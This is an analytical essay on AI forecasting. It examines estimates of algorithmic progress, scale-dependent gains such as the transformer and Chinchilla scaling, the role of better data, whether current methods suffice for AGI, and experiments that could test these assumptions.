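Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this approach treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. But a company with unusually good methods might choose to use less data. Its models would then perform well with little data, which would make data look less useful than it is. A year's improvement in methods would seem to be worth more extra data than it really is, so the estimate of algorithmic progress would be too high.

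Ho's fit gives an exponent of about 0.04 for data, whereas controlled experiments give about 0.37. Whitfill calculates that this difference could lead Ho's fit to overstate the rate of algorithmic progress ninefold. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

Whitfill stresses that the ninefold figure is only a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also run the other way. In one of his simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 93% when better methods were used with smaller datasets and 16.5% when they were used with larger ones.

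More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates that methods become about six times as efficient each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, finds a 16- to 60-fold gain a year. It tracks the models that match an earlier level of ability with the least training compute. Some of these may have learned from larger models, and the estimate leaves out the compute used to train those larger models.

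*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three sources agree on halving times of six to eight months, but one of these is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who co-led the 22,000-fold study, now guesses that the rate is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold.

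Ho also explains why that guess is hard to believe. Tenfold annual progress would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two models' designs don't look that different.

### Testing the methods one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing efficiency by running *ablations*, experiments that replace one part of a model at a time and measure how much performance suffers. They used a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

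| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (the step between multiplications) | 1.17 |
| Newer way to represent the order of words | 1.44 |
| Rescaling numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Newer rule for updating parameters | 1.67 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Together, the changes produced a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the main type of language model before transformers. Multiplying the separate estimates would have given a 21.7-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing the changes separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test would exaggerate how much the new engine improved cars.

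They then added estimates from other studies for three changes they couldn't easily test: better data, better ways to divide text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This raised the total gain to about 76, still some 290 times less than 22,000.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they varied the size of the models. An LSTM reads text in order and has to compress everything it has read into a fixed set of numbers, whereas a transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. The researchers trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to each:

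transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁹³

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷

To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. When the transformer's compute rises tenfold, the LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute as before, so the transformer's compute-equivalent gain rises 2.4-fold. Because this gain grows with the size of the training run, the transformer is a *scale-dependent improvement*. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a gain of 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower one. They extrapolate to a gain of 77 at the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

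Most of the smaller changes didn't have this effect. Reversing four improvements made to transformers after 2017 barely changed the curve's exponent, which went from 0.093 to 0.089.

Hoffmann's correction to the split between model size and data is another scale-dependent improvement, because the old and new rules diverge as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues combine these results into an estimate for a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

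| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts models | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain on a log scale. Ho's figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times the reconstructed total, and the researchers suggest that better data, better tokens and many minor improvements could explain the difference.

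The transformer's growing advantage is well supported at the model sizes tested, but the 88% is mostly extrapolation. No model in the experiments had more than 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 is 6,000 times larger. The estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude in compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gave totals ranging from 485 to 35,860.

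A clean fit to small models can be wrong, as Kaplan's split was. There is little research on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. However, Gundlach and colleagues may also have underestimated how much gains depend on scale. They assume that mixture-of-experts models give at most a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. The gain is sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at only 10²⁰ in the other.

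### How much of it was better data?

Ho's original method couldn't distinguish better algorithms from better training data. If a developer removed spam from the training data and the model then learned faster, the method would count the gain as an algorithmic improvement. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that calling all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic progress" is misleading.

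Ho largely accepts this in his Epoch AI article. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully processed and often synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. They can also use distillation, which trains a model on the output of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Distillation can reproduce an existing ability with much less compute, but it doesn't by itself show how to train a better teacher.

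Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) directly compares the gains from newer data and newer training recipes. The researchers took one published recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data improved scores on ten fairly easy tests as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and the newest recipe improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

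Changing both the recipe and the data improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is again less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7. The balance between the two might also differ in large models. The researchers suspect that small models benefit most from careful filtering, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. And many innovations in model design, such as those that keep long training runs stable, matter mainly because they make very large runs possible.

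If data explains most of the gain, forecasters can't assume that algorithmic progress will continue just because researchers keep having ideas. Most of the text collections in the experiment come from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by selecting better from a fixed archive. Synthetic data might extend the trend, but the experiment didn't test it.

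### Effective compute is not one number

Davidson's formula multiplies physical compute by the efficiency of algorithms. If efficiency depends on compute, the result depends on the size of the training run and on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that get larger but introduce no new algorithms. Compared with LSTMs, the models' algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models show a constant twofold gain, so the rate of progress is zero.

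This complicates forecasts measured in 2020-FLOP. According to Gundlach's formula, switching from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget, more than 200 at Grok 4's, and more than three million at 10³⁵ FLOP. A model that needed 10³⁵ FLOP with Kaplan's split would need only about 3 × 10²⁸ with Chinchilla's. These figures are very long extrapolations, and they don't correct Cotra's estimate, because she didn't use Kaplan's split. But they show how much a forecast can depend on what counts as a 2020 method. The experts of 2020 might well have found the better split in the few years of experiments that Davidson allows them.

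Because algorithmic gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. The 63% annual gain over LSTMs is for compute growing 4.1-fold a year. If compute only doubled each year, the same relationship would give an annual gain of about 27%. Forethought, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's study, estimates that methods improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 along the actual path of compute, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every seven months in the first case and every 13 months in the second.

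Two observations suggest that the effect could be smaller in practice. Ho points out that abilities improved a lot in the year before his article, although training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek, while short of hardware, developed methods that gave leading performance without leading amounts of compute. A hardware shortage may lead researchers to look for improvements that work at a fixed scale.

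### Davidson's reply

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers what would happen if AI took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed roughly constant. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms produce better AI researchers, who improve algorithms faster still. Many models of this process depend on a ratio:

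r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is high enough, progress accelerates without more hardware. Davidson agrees that scale-dependent improvements make past estimates of r too high, because compute was growing when researchers measured the gains. But he thinks the error is small if companies compare each model with a recent one.

He uses invented numbers to show two ways of calculating the gain. In his example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026.

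| | Use the full 2026 model | Retrain with 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with 2026 algorithms | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Compute that 2025 algorithms would need to match it | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Davidson guesses that companies use the calculation in the middle column. The calculation in the right column is a better guide to what would happen if compute stayed constant, because it leaves out the benefit of running new algorithms with more compute.

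By his argument, comparisons over a year or less are much safer than those over a decade. The 2025 and 2026 models are both transformers, so the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs cancels out. Even a new method as scale-dependent as the transformer would gain only about 1.5-fold from tripling the compute, according to Gundlach's curves.

A small error could still change the conclusion. In Davidson's example, replacing 3.3 with 2.5 lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore r, by about a quarter. If the threshold is 1, an r of 1.2 would fall below it, to 0.9. Current estimates are close to the threshold. Karthik Tadepalli, in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), finds a software intelligence explosion in 49% of simulations and describes efficiency progress as "on the knife-edge". Davidson is also guessing how companies measure progress,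 and he asks them to publish the data needed to check.

His reply is a weaker defense of forecasts based on public data. Ho's 22,000-fold estimate covers nine years in which compute grew a millionfold, so annual comparisons inside companies can't fix the problem in that estimate.

### Does research itself need compute?

Compute can also affect algorithmic progress by allowing larger experiments, because the results of small ones can be misleading. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ideas can also fail in small models but work in large ones. Teaching GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, but the same idea proved extremely valuable in larger models.

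Forethought adds that scale makes some discoveries easier. With enough compute, even a badly built transformer would beat a carefully tuned LSTM, so researchers would need less skill to notice the improvement. On this view, compute growth makes new methods easier to find and more valuable, which supports the research-input reading.

How much a shortage of compute would slow research depends on whether more researchers, human or AI, can make up for it. Suppose research output depends equally on labour and experiment compute, according to the kind of formula Davidson uses for automation:

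output = [½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If labour grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed, output rises about 30-fold when ρ is 0.5 but only 3.3-fold when ρ is −0.5. In the second case, no amount of extra labour could raise output more than fourfold. The value of ρ therefore largely determines whether a million AI researchers could make rapid progress using today's chips.

Past trends are poor evidence about ρ because research staff and experiment compute grew together. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that this is why experts disagree so widely.

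Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead examine how much overall research speeds up as models improve. In their model, progress would keep accelerating without growth in compute or staff if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the increase at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and think it is rising. They also warn that the effect could weaken if experiment compute became scarce. This rough estimate suggests that AI research still depends on growth in compute, staff or both.

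A rough calculation with METR's time horizon shows how much this could matter. In 2025 the horizon doubled about every 135 days, while effective compute grew about 15-fold a year, fivefold from physical compute and threefold from algorithms. Suppose the horizon depends only on effective compute, as a power law, and that growth in physical compute slows from fivefold to twofold:

| Annual growth in physical compute | Annual gain from algorithms | Horizon doubles every | Time to grow 100-fold |
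|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 4.4 months | 2.5 years |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 6.7 months | 3.7 years |
| 2-fold | 1.6-fold | 10.3 months | 5.7 years |

In the last row, algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth. A hundredfold increase in the horizon would take it from two hours to five working weeks. The slowdown in compute delays this by a little over a year if algorithms improve independently, and by more than three years if they depend fully on compute. The actual delay is probably between the two, because gains from better data or cleverer use of existing chips needn't slow as much as compute growth does.

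## Could some abilities need new ideas however much compute is used?

A compute-equivalent gain is finite only if the older method could have matched the new one's performance with more compute. Many researchers think today's methods lack some abilities and that more compute, however much, would not provide them. If they are right about even one ability that transformative AI requires, no amount of compute would be enough to build it with today's methods, so forecasters would have no compute requirement to start from.

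### What do AI researchers think?

The most widely cited survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Of the 475 participants, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Participants could skip topics, and about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other physical systems, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

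The wording doesn't specify how much compute to assume. Someone who thinks 10³⁶ FLOP would be enough, but that nobody will ever afford it, could reasonably answer "unlikely". It is also unclear whether "current approaches" included reasoning models, which were just appearing when the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The meaning of "AGI" has also shifted since it was a technical term, as Musser describes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

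Newer evidence of expert opinion is less direct. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that Stanford's long-running study of AI now describes scaling as hitting limits. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, covers a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but researchers could favour a slowdown whether or not they think scaling is enough.

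Researchers' forecasts have also been unstable. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey in which the median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted a year before. If researchers' opinions about dates can shift that much in a year, we shouldn't put much weight on their opinions about what unlimited compute could do.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said we won't reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) (Fortune, 2025). He thinks LLMs lack a model of the world and the ability to plan, and proposes networks that learn by predicting abstract descriptions of what they observe. Meta's RoboJEPA applies this idea to robots, and its results still improved with compute. A new approach may therefore change how much compute AI needs without making compute unimportant.

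Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the most detailed argument in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and expects a return to research, "just with big computers". He thinks a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but "something important" will still be missing.

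Sutskever also thinks ideas are now scarcer than compute. AlexNet needed only two chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer won people over because researchers kept testing it at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Their exchange suggests that finding an idea may take only modest compute, but convincing others that it works takes far more.

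Everyone quoted here has something at stake, so their arguments have to be judged on their merits. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, so its success depends on ideas mattering more than scale. Fortune points out that predictions of imminent AGI by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy.

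### Learning from few examples

Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he considers the most fundamental problem. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model is trained on and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

Evolution might explain the difference by giving people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, but doubts it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning. His argument is suggestive, but mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as language and a sense of space.

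The most direct evidence that larger networks won't solve the problem is Hilton and colleagues' estimate that an infinitely large network would still need about 10,000 times as much play as a person to learn StarPilot. But that network had no prior training. Defenders of scaling can reply that pre-training stands in for both evolution and childhood learning, so we should count only the examples a trained model needs to learn a new task. Cotra had this kind of meta-learning in mind.

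François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published in 2019, tests whether some abilities need new ideas however much compute is used. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule connecting them and apply it to a new grid. In late 2023, the best program solved 31% of the hidden puzzles, while people averaged 84%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that as language models grew larger over four years, their score rose only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5%. It had trained on the public practice puzzles and used an enormous amount of inference compute, but it still had to work out rules it hadn't seen.

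A model can learn a new rule from a few examples if the problem is small and self-contained. Models are at an earlier stage in learning physical skills. Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 can often copy a short robot task after one brief demonstration, which is impressive but far from learning a trade.

Sutskever also suggests that human neurons may do more computation than we think. If so, part of our advantage could come from compute. Cotra's estimates based on the brain would then be too low, but the sufficiency assumption could still be true.

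### Learning after deployment

A language model can use examples in its prompt, but its parameters stay fixed after training, so whatever it works out is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it. A new employee, by contrast, gets better at the job for months. Sutskever thinks the term "AGI" has misled people, because a human lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning. He would rather build something like a very bright fifteen-year-old who can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

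Researchers can't simply keep training a network continuously, because of *catastrophic forgetting*. When a network trains on a new task, it changes parameters that older skills depend on. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind trained one network on a series of digit-recognition tasks. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell as the network learned later ones. They greatly reduced this loss, without using a larger network, through a new method that identified the parameters that mattered most for the old tasks and made them harder to change.

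Developers can also work around the problem by giving a model a longer prompt, letting it keep notes and search them, or retraining it regularly on records of its work. More compute makes all of these more practical. A company that could afford to retrain its model every night would have something close to continual learning, provided the new training didn't damage old skills. Copies of one model could also learn different jobs and combine what they had learned, which people can't do.

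In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning among the missing ingredients, along with working memory, much longer context and reliable decisions in interactive environments. They describe a "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe of pre-training, later fine-tuning and longer reasoning can't reach human-level AGI without additions. But they regard work on these additions as an evolution of the current approach, because a large community is already pursuing it with the most advanced models. They therefore reject the idea that more compute is enough with today's methods unchanged, but they don't rule out steady progress.

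### Reasoning far from the training data

In late 2023, critics of Davidson's model argued that extra compute would never make 2020-era models reliable in unfamiliar situations. They said such models learn which things tend to occur together rather than principles they could apply elsewhere. The critics expected researchers to solve this eventually, but thought automation might stall until then.

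Two experiments from that year support them. Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues trained transformers to recognise mathematical functions from examples in the prompt. The transformers did almost as well as possible on the types of function in their training data, even rare ones, but failed on simple functions of other types. To study what they called the *reversal curse*, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", then asked for the name that went with B. The models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one, and larger models did no better.

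The reversal curse is unusually good evidence against scaling, because researchers tested models of different sizes and the larger ones did no better. But a model can usually reverse "A is B" when that sentence is in its prompt, so a model with a search tool can look up the fact and answer correctly, even though its training still has the same flaw. An inability that scaling doesn't fix in one part of a system therefore needn't limit the whole system.

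Sutskever sees a similar weakness in newer models. In his example, a coding assistant fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspects that companies choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. He compares the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and expects a student who does well after 100 hours to have the better career. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that training on mathematics helped with some other subjects and hurt others. High test scores may therefore hide how narrow an ability is.

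### Long projects with little feedback

On a long project, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it gets a score to learn from. Hilton and colleagues' digit experiment suggests that such long delays greatly increase the compute needed for training.

People can learn from a mistake before they see the final result. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. A *value function* gives an AI system a similar signal by estimating, partway through, how well an attempt is going. If a model spends a thousand steps on a proof and the value function then indicates that the approach is hopeless, the model can learn straight away not to try that approach.

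Sutskever thinks evolution may have built part of our value function into our emotions. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever is unsure whether pre-training can supply what the man had lost. The story is only an analogy, but it shows how someone can do well on tests and still be unable to manage their own life.

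Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but concedes that anything they can do is possible without them, "just more slowly". If so, more compute could replace the missing idea, at least where a computer can simulate the project. But it can't make a real company or a clinical trial produce results sooner. If a model needed 10,000 scored attempts at running a business for a year, developers would need 10,000 businesses or a very good simulation of one.

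By late 2026, AI could finish some very long projects. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of Bun, a software tool with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But the model gets plenty of feedback on such a project, because the new program has to behave like the old one. METR's November results show much less progress on work that requires judgement, where the model gets no similar feedback when it goes wrong.

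### What does the mathematics of 2026 show?

People who doubt scaling have repeatedly named abilities that AI lacked but later acquired. In 2023, critics' evidence included the difficulty models had multiplying large numbers. Three years later, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results from AI. An OpenAI system proved that smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, or "blow up", in finite time when an outside force pushes the fluid. AI also produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. In October, OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reports 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given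 the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

These results refute the strong claim that models can only repeat what is in their training data, because the models solved open problems whose answers nobody had written down. The proofs may still combine known techniques, as many human proofs do. The results are also evidence against a common view in the AAAI survey, where 61.8% of those who answered thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. A proof checker is a symbolic program, but it only checks the argument and does not find it.

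The progress most plausibly came from both scaling and new training methods, with the new methods making it worthwhile to use more compute. The clearest comparison is from early 2025, when the small reasoning model o3-mini easily beat the much larger GPT-4.5 on a mathematics competition. A new way of training therefore helped more than a large increase in pre-training. But once OpenAI had that method, using more compute for it raised scores again. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments also suggest that reinforcement learning works better on a model with better pre-training. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its 2026 model to show how much scaling and the new method each contributed.

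Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field because a proof is right or wrong, a computer can often check it, and failed attempts waste only compute. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of the problems it received, which is extraordinary in mathematics. A consultant whose advice was good 9% of the time would be useless unless the client could tell which advice was good. The October results are therefore strong evidence about reasoning on new problems, but provide little evidence about continual learning or about work that nobody can check.

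### Why success and failure prove so little

The sufficiency assumption could be false even if AI mastered every cognitive task, because Cotra and Davidson stated it for the methods of 2020. The systems that proved these theorems used newer methods. Their success shows that some method works with the compute now available, but not that a 2020 method would have worked with 10³⁶ FLOP, or with any amount.

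A missing ability also does little to prove that new ideas are needed, because someone who believes more compute is enough can always say that the model was too small. Even after adjusting for better algorithms, Grok 4's training compute was ten million times smaller than Davidson's estimate of what AGI would require.

*Position* (2026), a paper that favours systems of AI agents over a single large model, uses scaling laws to argue that a bottleneck is inevitable because returns to scaling diminish. It is responding to DeepMind researchers, whom it quotes as writing in 2022 that scaling data, compute and parameters could produce an agent able to learn an even larger number of tasks. Diminishing returns increase the compute needed to reach an ability, but they would put it out of reach only if they fell to zero before the ability appeared.

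More useful evidence comes from cases where the method stays the same while compute grows. The reversal curse and the early ARC scores are roughly of this kind, and both seem to be evidence that scaling isn't enough. But flat scores can mislead, because success on a task with many steps can stay near zero through large increases in compute before it rises.

Forecasters can still use effective compute as a summary of overall progress if new methods keep arriving at a steady rate. The 2020 requirement would then be little more than an accounting convention, and the forecast would depend on researchers continuing to have ideas, which is much harder to extrapolate than the number of chips.

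### Are reasoning models a new paradigm?

Davidson's framework allows for better algorithms but assumes that AGI won't require a new paradigm. Reasoning models are a good test of whether anyone can tell a better algorithm from a new paradigm.

Reasoning models are ordinary progress if judged by their parts. They are still transformers that produce one token at a time, and reinforcement learning is decades old. Genewein and colleagues reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or ways of optimising a network. Reasoning models also fit within Davidson's scenario, which gives the experts of 2020 two to five years to run experiments. OpenAI released o1 about four years after Cotra's report, with far less compute than Davidson imagines. But that much time and compute would cover almost anything researchers have invented since 2020.

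A stricter test is whether the old method could have matched the new one with a finite amount of extra compute. Suppose GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4o, and every further tenfold increase would improve the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. GPT-4o scored 9% on the mathematics competition and GPT-4.5 scored 37%, so the odds rose about sixfold. Reaching o3-mini's 87% would require another elevenfold rise in the odds, which would take about 23 times GPT-4.5's compute. On these assumptions, the reasoning method has a finite compute-equivalent gain and counts as algorithmic progress.

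However, if scores from pre-training alone would have levelled off at 60%, no amount of pre-training compute would have matched o3-mini, and the same method would count as a new idea. Nobody has trained the larger model, so we don't know which is true. The answer could also differ between tasks. Pre-training might eventually have produced good competition scores but never the ability to work through an unfamiliar ARC puzzle.

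The blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* notes that some researchers thought AI needed something more when GPT-4 came out, and that reasoning models and tool use have since arrived. Supporters of scaling can count these as refinements, while sceptics can count them as the missing ideas. Both descriptions fit the history, but they lead to different forecasts. If reasoning was a refinement, continual learning may be one too, and might arrive through routine improvements. But if reasoning was a separate discovery, the date of the next one depends on when somebody has the idea. The post quotes John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, as saying "it's hard to know what we need".

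## What experiments or data would test the assumption?

Most evidence about scaling comes from models that companies built to sell, so compute, data and methods usually changed together. Experiments could vary them separately, or at least have forecasters record their predictions before seeing the results. The costs below assume Grok 4's training cost of about a dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP and exclude staff and failed attempts.

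### Predictions made before a large run

A company about to train a large model is well placed to test conversion, the claim that lower error turns into useful ability. It would first train small models with the same method, using a ten-thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth of the planned compute. From these it would predict the large model's loss and its success rate on perhaps 100 tasks, with an 80% interval for each. It would then give the predictions, encrypted if necessary, to an outside body to hold until the model came out.

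Many of the tasks should be ones that the small models almost never complete, because forecasts of full automation depend on such tasks. OpenAI ran a limited version of this test when it registered predictions of GPT-4's programming scores before training finished, but it left out the hardest problems.

If the method works, about 80 of the 100 results should fall inside their intervals. A much lower number would count against conversion, especially if the loss prediction was right. One run isn't enough, because a model that is better than expected will probably beat most of its predictions at once. The predictions should also be more accurate than a forecast that extends recent scores by date and ignores compute. Otherwise, their success might only show that AI keeps improving, whether or not compute is the reason.

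Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than cost. For a run the size of Grok 4's, the small models would cost about $5 million, and developers train such models anyway.

Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. They would check whether the resulting models can handle unfamiliar reasoning, questions about cause and effect, and long problems with many steps. Good results would support the assumption that more compute is enough, while brittle performance would suggest that current methods lack something. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's cost, the first such run would come around the end of 2027 and use roughly 50 times Grok 4's compute. If spending only doubles each year, it would come in late 2029.

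A run that large would test continuation and attainability directly. It would be much weaker evidence about what compute achieves alone, because the company would surely use new methods and data as well. Training a smaller model with the same recipe and a hundredth of the compute would largely fix this, and would add only 1% to the cost. If the small model failed at unfamiliar tasks and the large one succeeded, the difference would come from scale. Choosing the tasks is harder. Sarma and colleagues say that designing tests to distinguish real generalisation from skilful use of familiar examples is an unsolved problem.

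They also recommend several kinds of forecasting research: tournaments about intermediate milestones, tests with new questions every month, and independent attempts to find faults in influential models. They write that outsiders have not systematically replicated or stress-tested either Cotra's model or Davidson's. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. For example, forecasters could predict the best model's score in 2028 if the largest run uses 10²⁸ FLOP, and again if it uses only 10²⁷. The difference between a forecaster's two answers would show how much they think compute matters, although only one of the answers could be checked against what happens.

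### How much work can AI do?

Davidson had to guess the effective FLOP gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Researchers could start to measure this gap by testing AI on 1,000 tasks drawn at random from a government database of occupations, giving more weight to tasks that account for more of the economy's wages. They would build a realistic version of each task, and experienced workers would judge whether the AI's result was good enough to use without corrections. The researchers would then repeat the test on every major new model.

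Asking people how much AI helps them wouldn't be enough. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

Suppose the tasks between 20% and 100% are spread evenly along the gap. Each tenfold increase in effective compute should then add 20 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do if the gap is four orders of magnitude, but only 10 if it is eight. With 1,000 tasks, sampling error would be about three points either way, so once AI had passed the 20% mark, the test could distinguish the two cases after a single tenfold increase. That takes less than a year at the recent growth rate.

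The estimate of effective compute would be less precise than the estimate of the share. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is two- to sixfold a year, so effective compute may be growing 10- to 30-fold a year. A 20-point rise in one year would therefore imply a gap of four to six orders of magnitude. Researchers would also have to estimate effective compute without using scores on the same tasks. If they inferred it from how much of the work a model did, the relationship they were testing would be true by construction.

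If the share rose steadily with effective compute, that would support conversion and Davidson's use of a single scale for all tasks. If it stayed at 40% while effective compute grew by two orders of magnitude, that would suggest the remaining tasks need something besides more effective compute. Before that point, the results would provide little evidence about the hardest tasks, which might be much further along the scale than the even spacing implies.

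If each task cost $1,000 to build and $200 to grade, the first round would cost $1.2 million, and testing each later model would cost $200,000. A statistical agency or a group such as METR could run the test, as long as the tasks stayed secret. Partial versions are under way in the Remote Labor Index, METR's long tasks and Epoch AI's tests on its own work. All three track how well models do real work as they improve, but none uses a random sample of work from across the economy.

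### A robot study with enough trials

Coverage, the claim that scaling works in every field that matters, needs a separate test in each field. Robotics is a good place to start because few robot studies have varied compute, and those that did usually changed the data or the model too.

A better study would train a model for each of the 27 combinations of three amounts of data, three model sizes and three compute budgets, with each value four times the last. The researchers would vary compute, while keeping data and model size fixed, by changing how many times each model trains on the same recordings. Some models would repeat the recordings so often that they overfit, which would show where more compute can no longer replace data. With a top budget of 10²³ FLOP per run, all 27 runs would cost about $1.2 million.

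The researchers would then test every robot in homes that don't appear in the recordings. If larger models and more compute made the robots succeed more often there, using the same recordings, that would support coverage. If only adding recordings helped, that would count against coverage.

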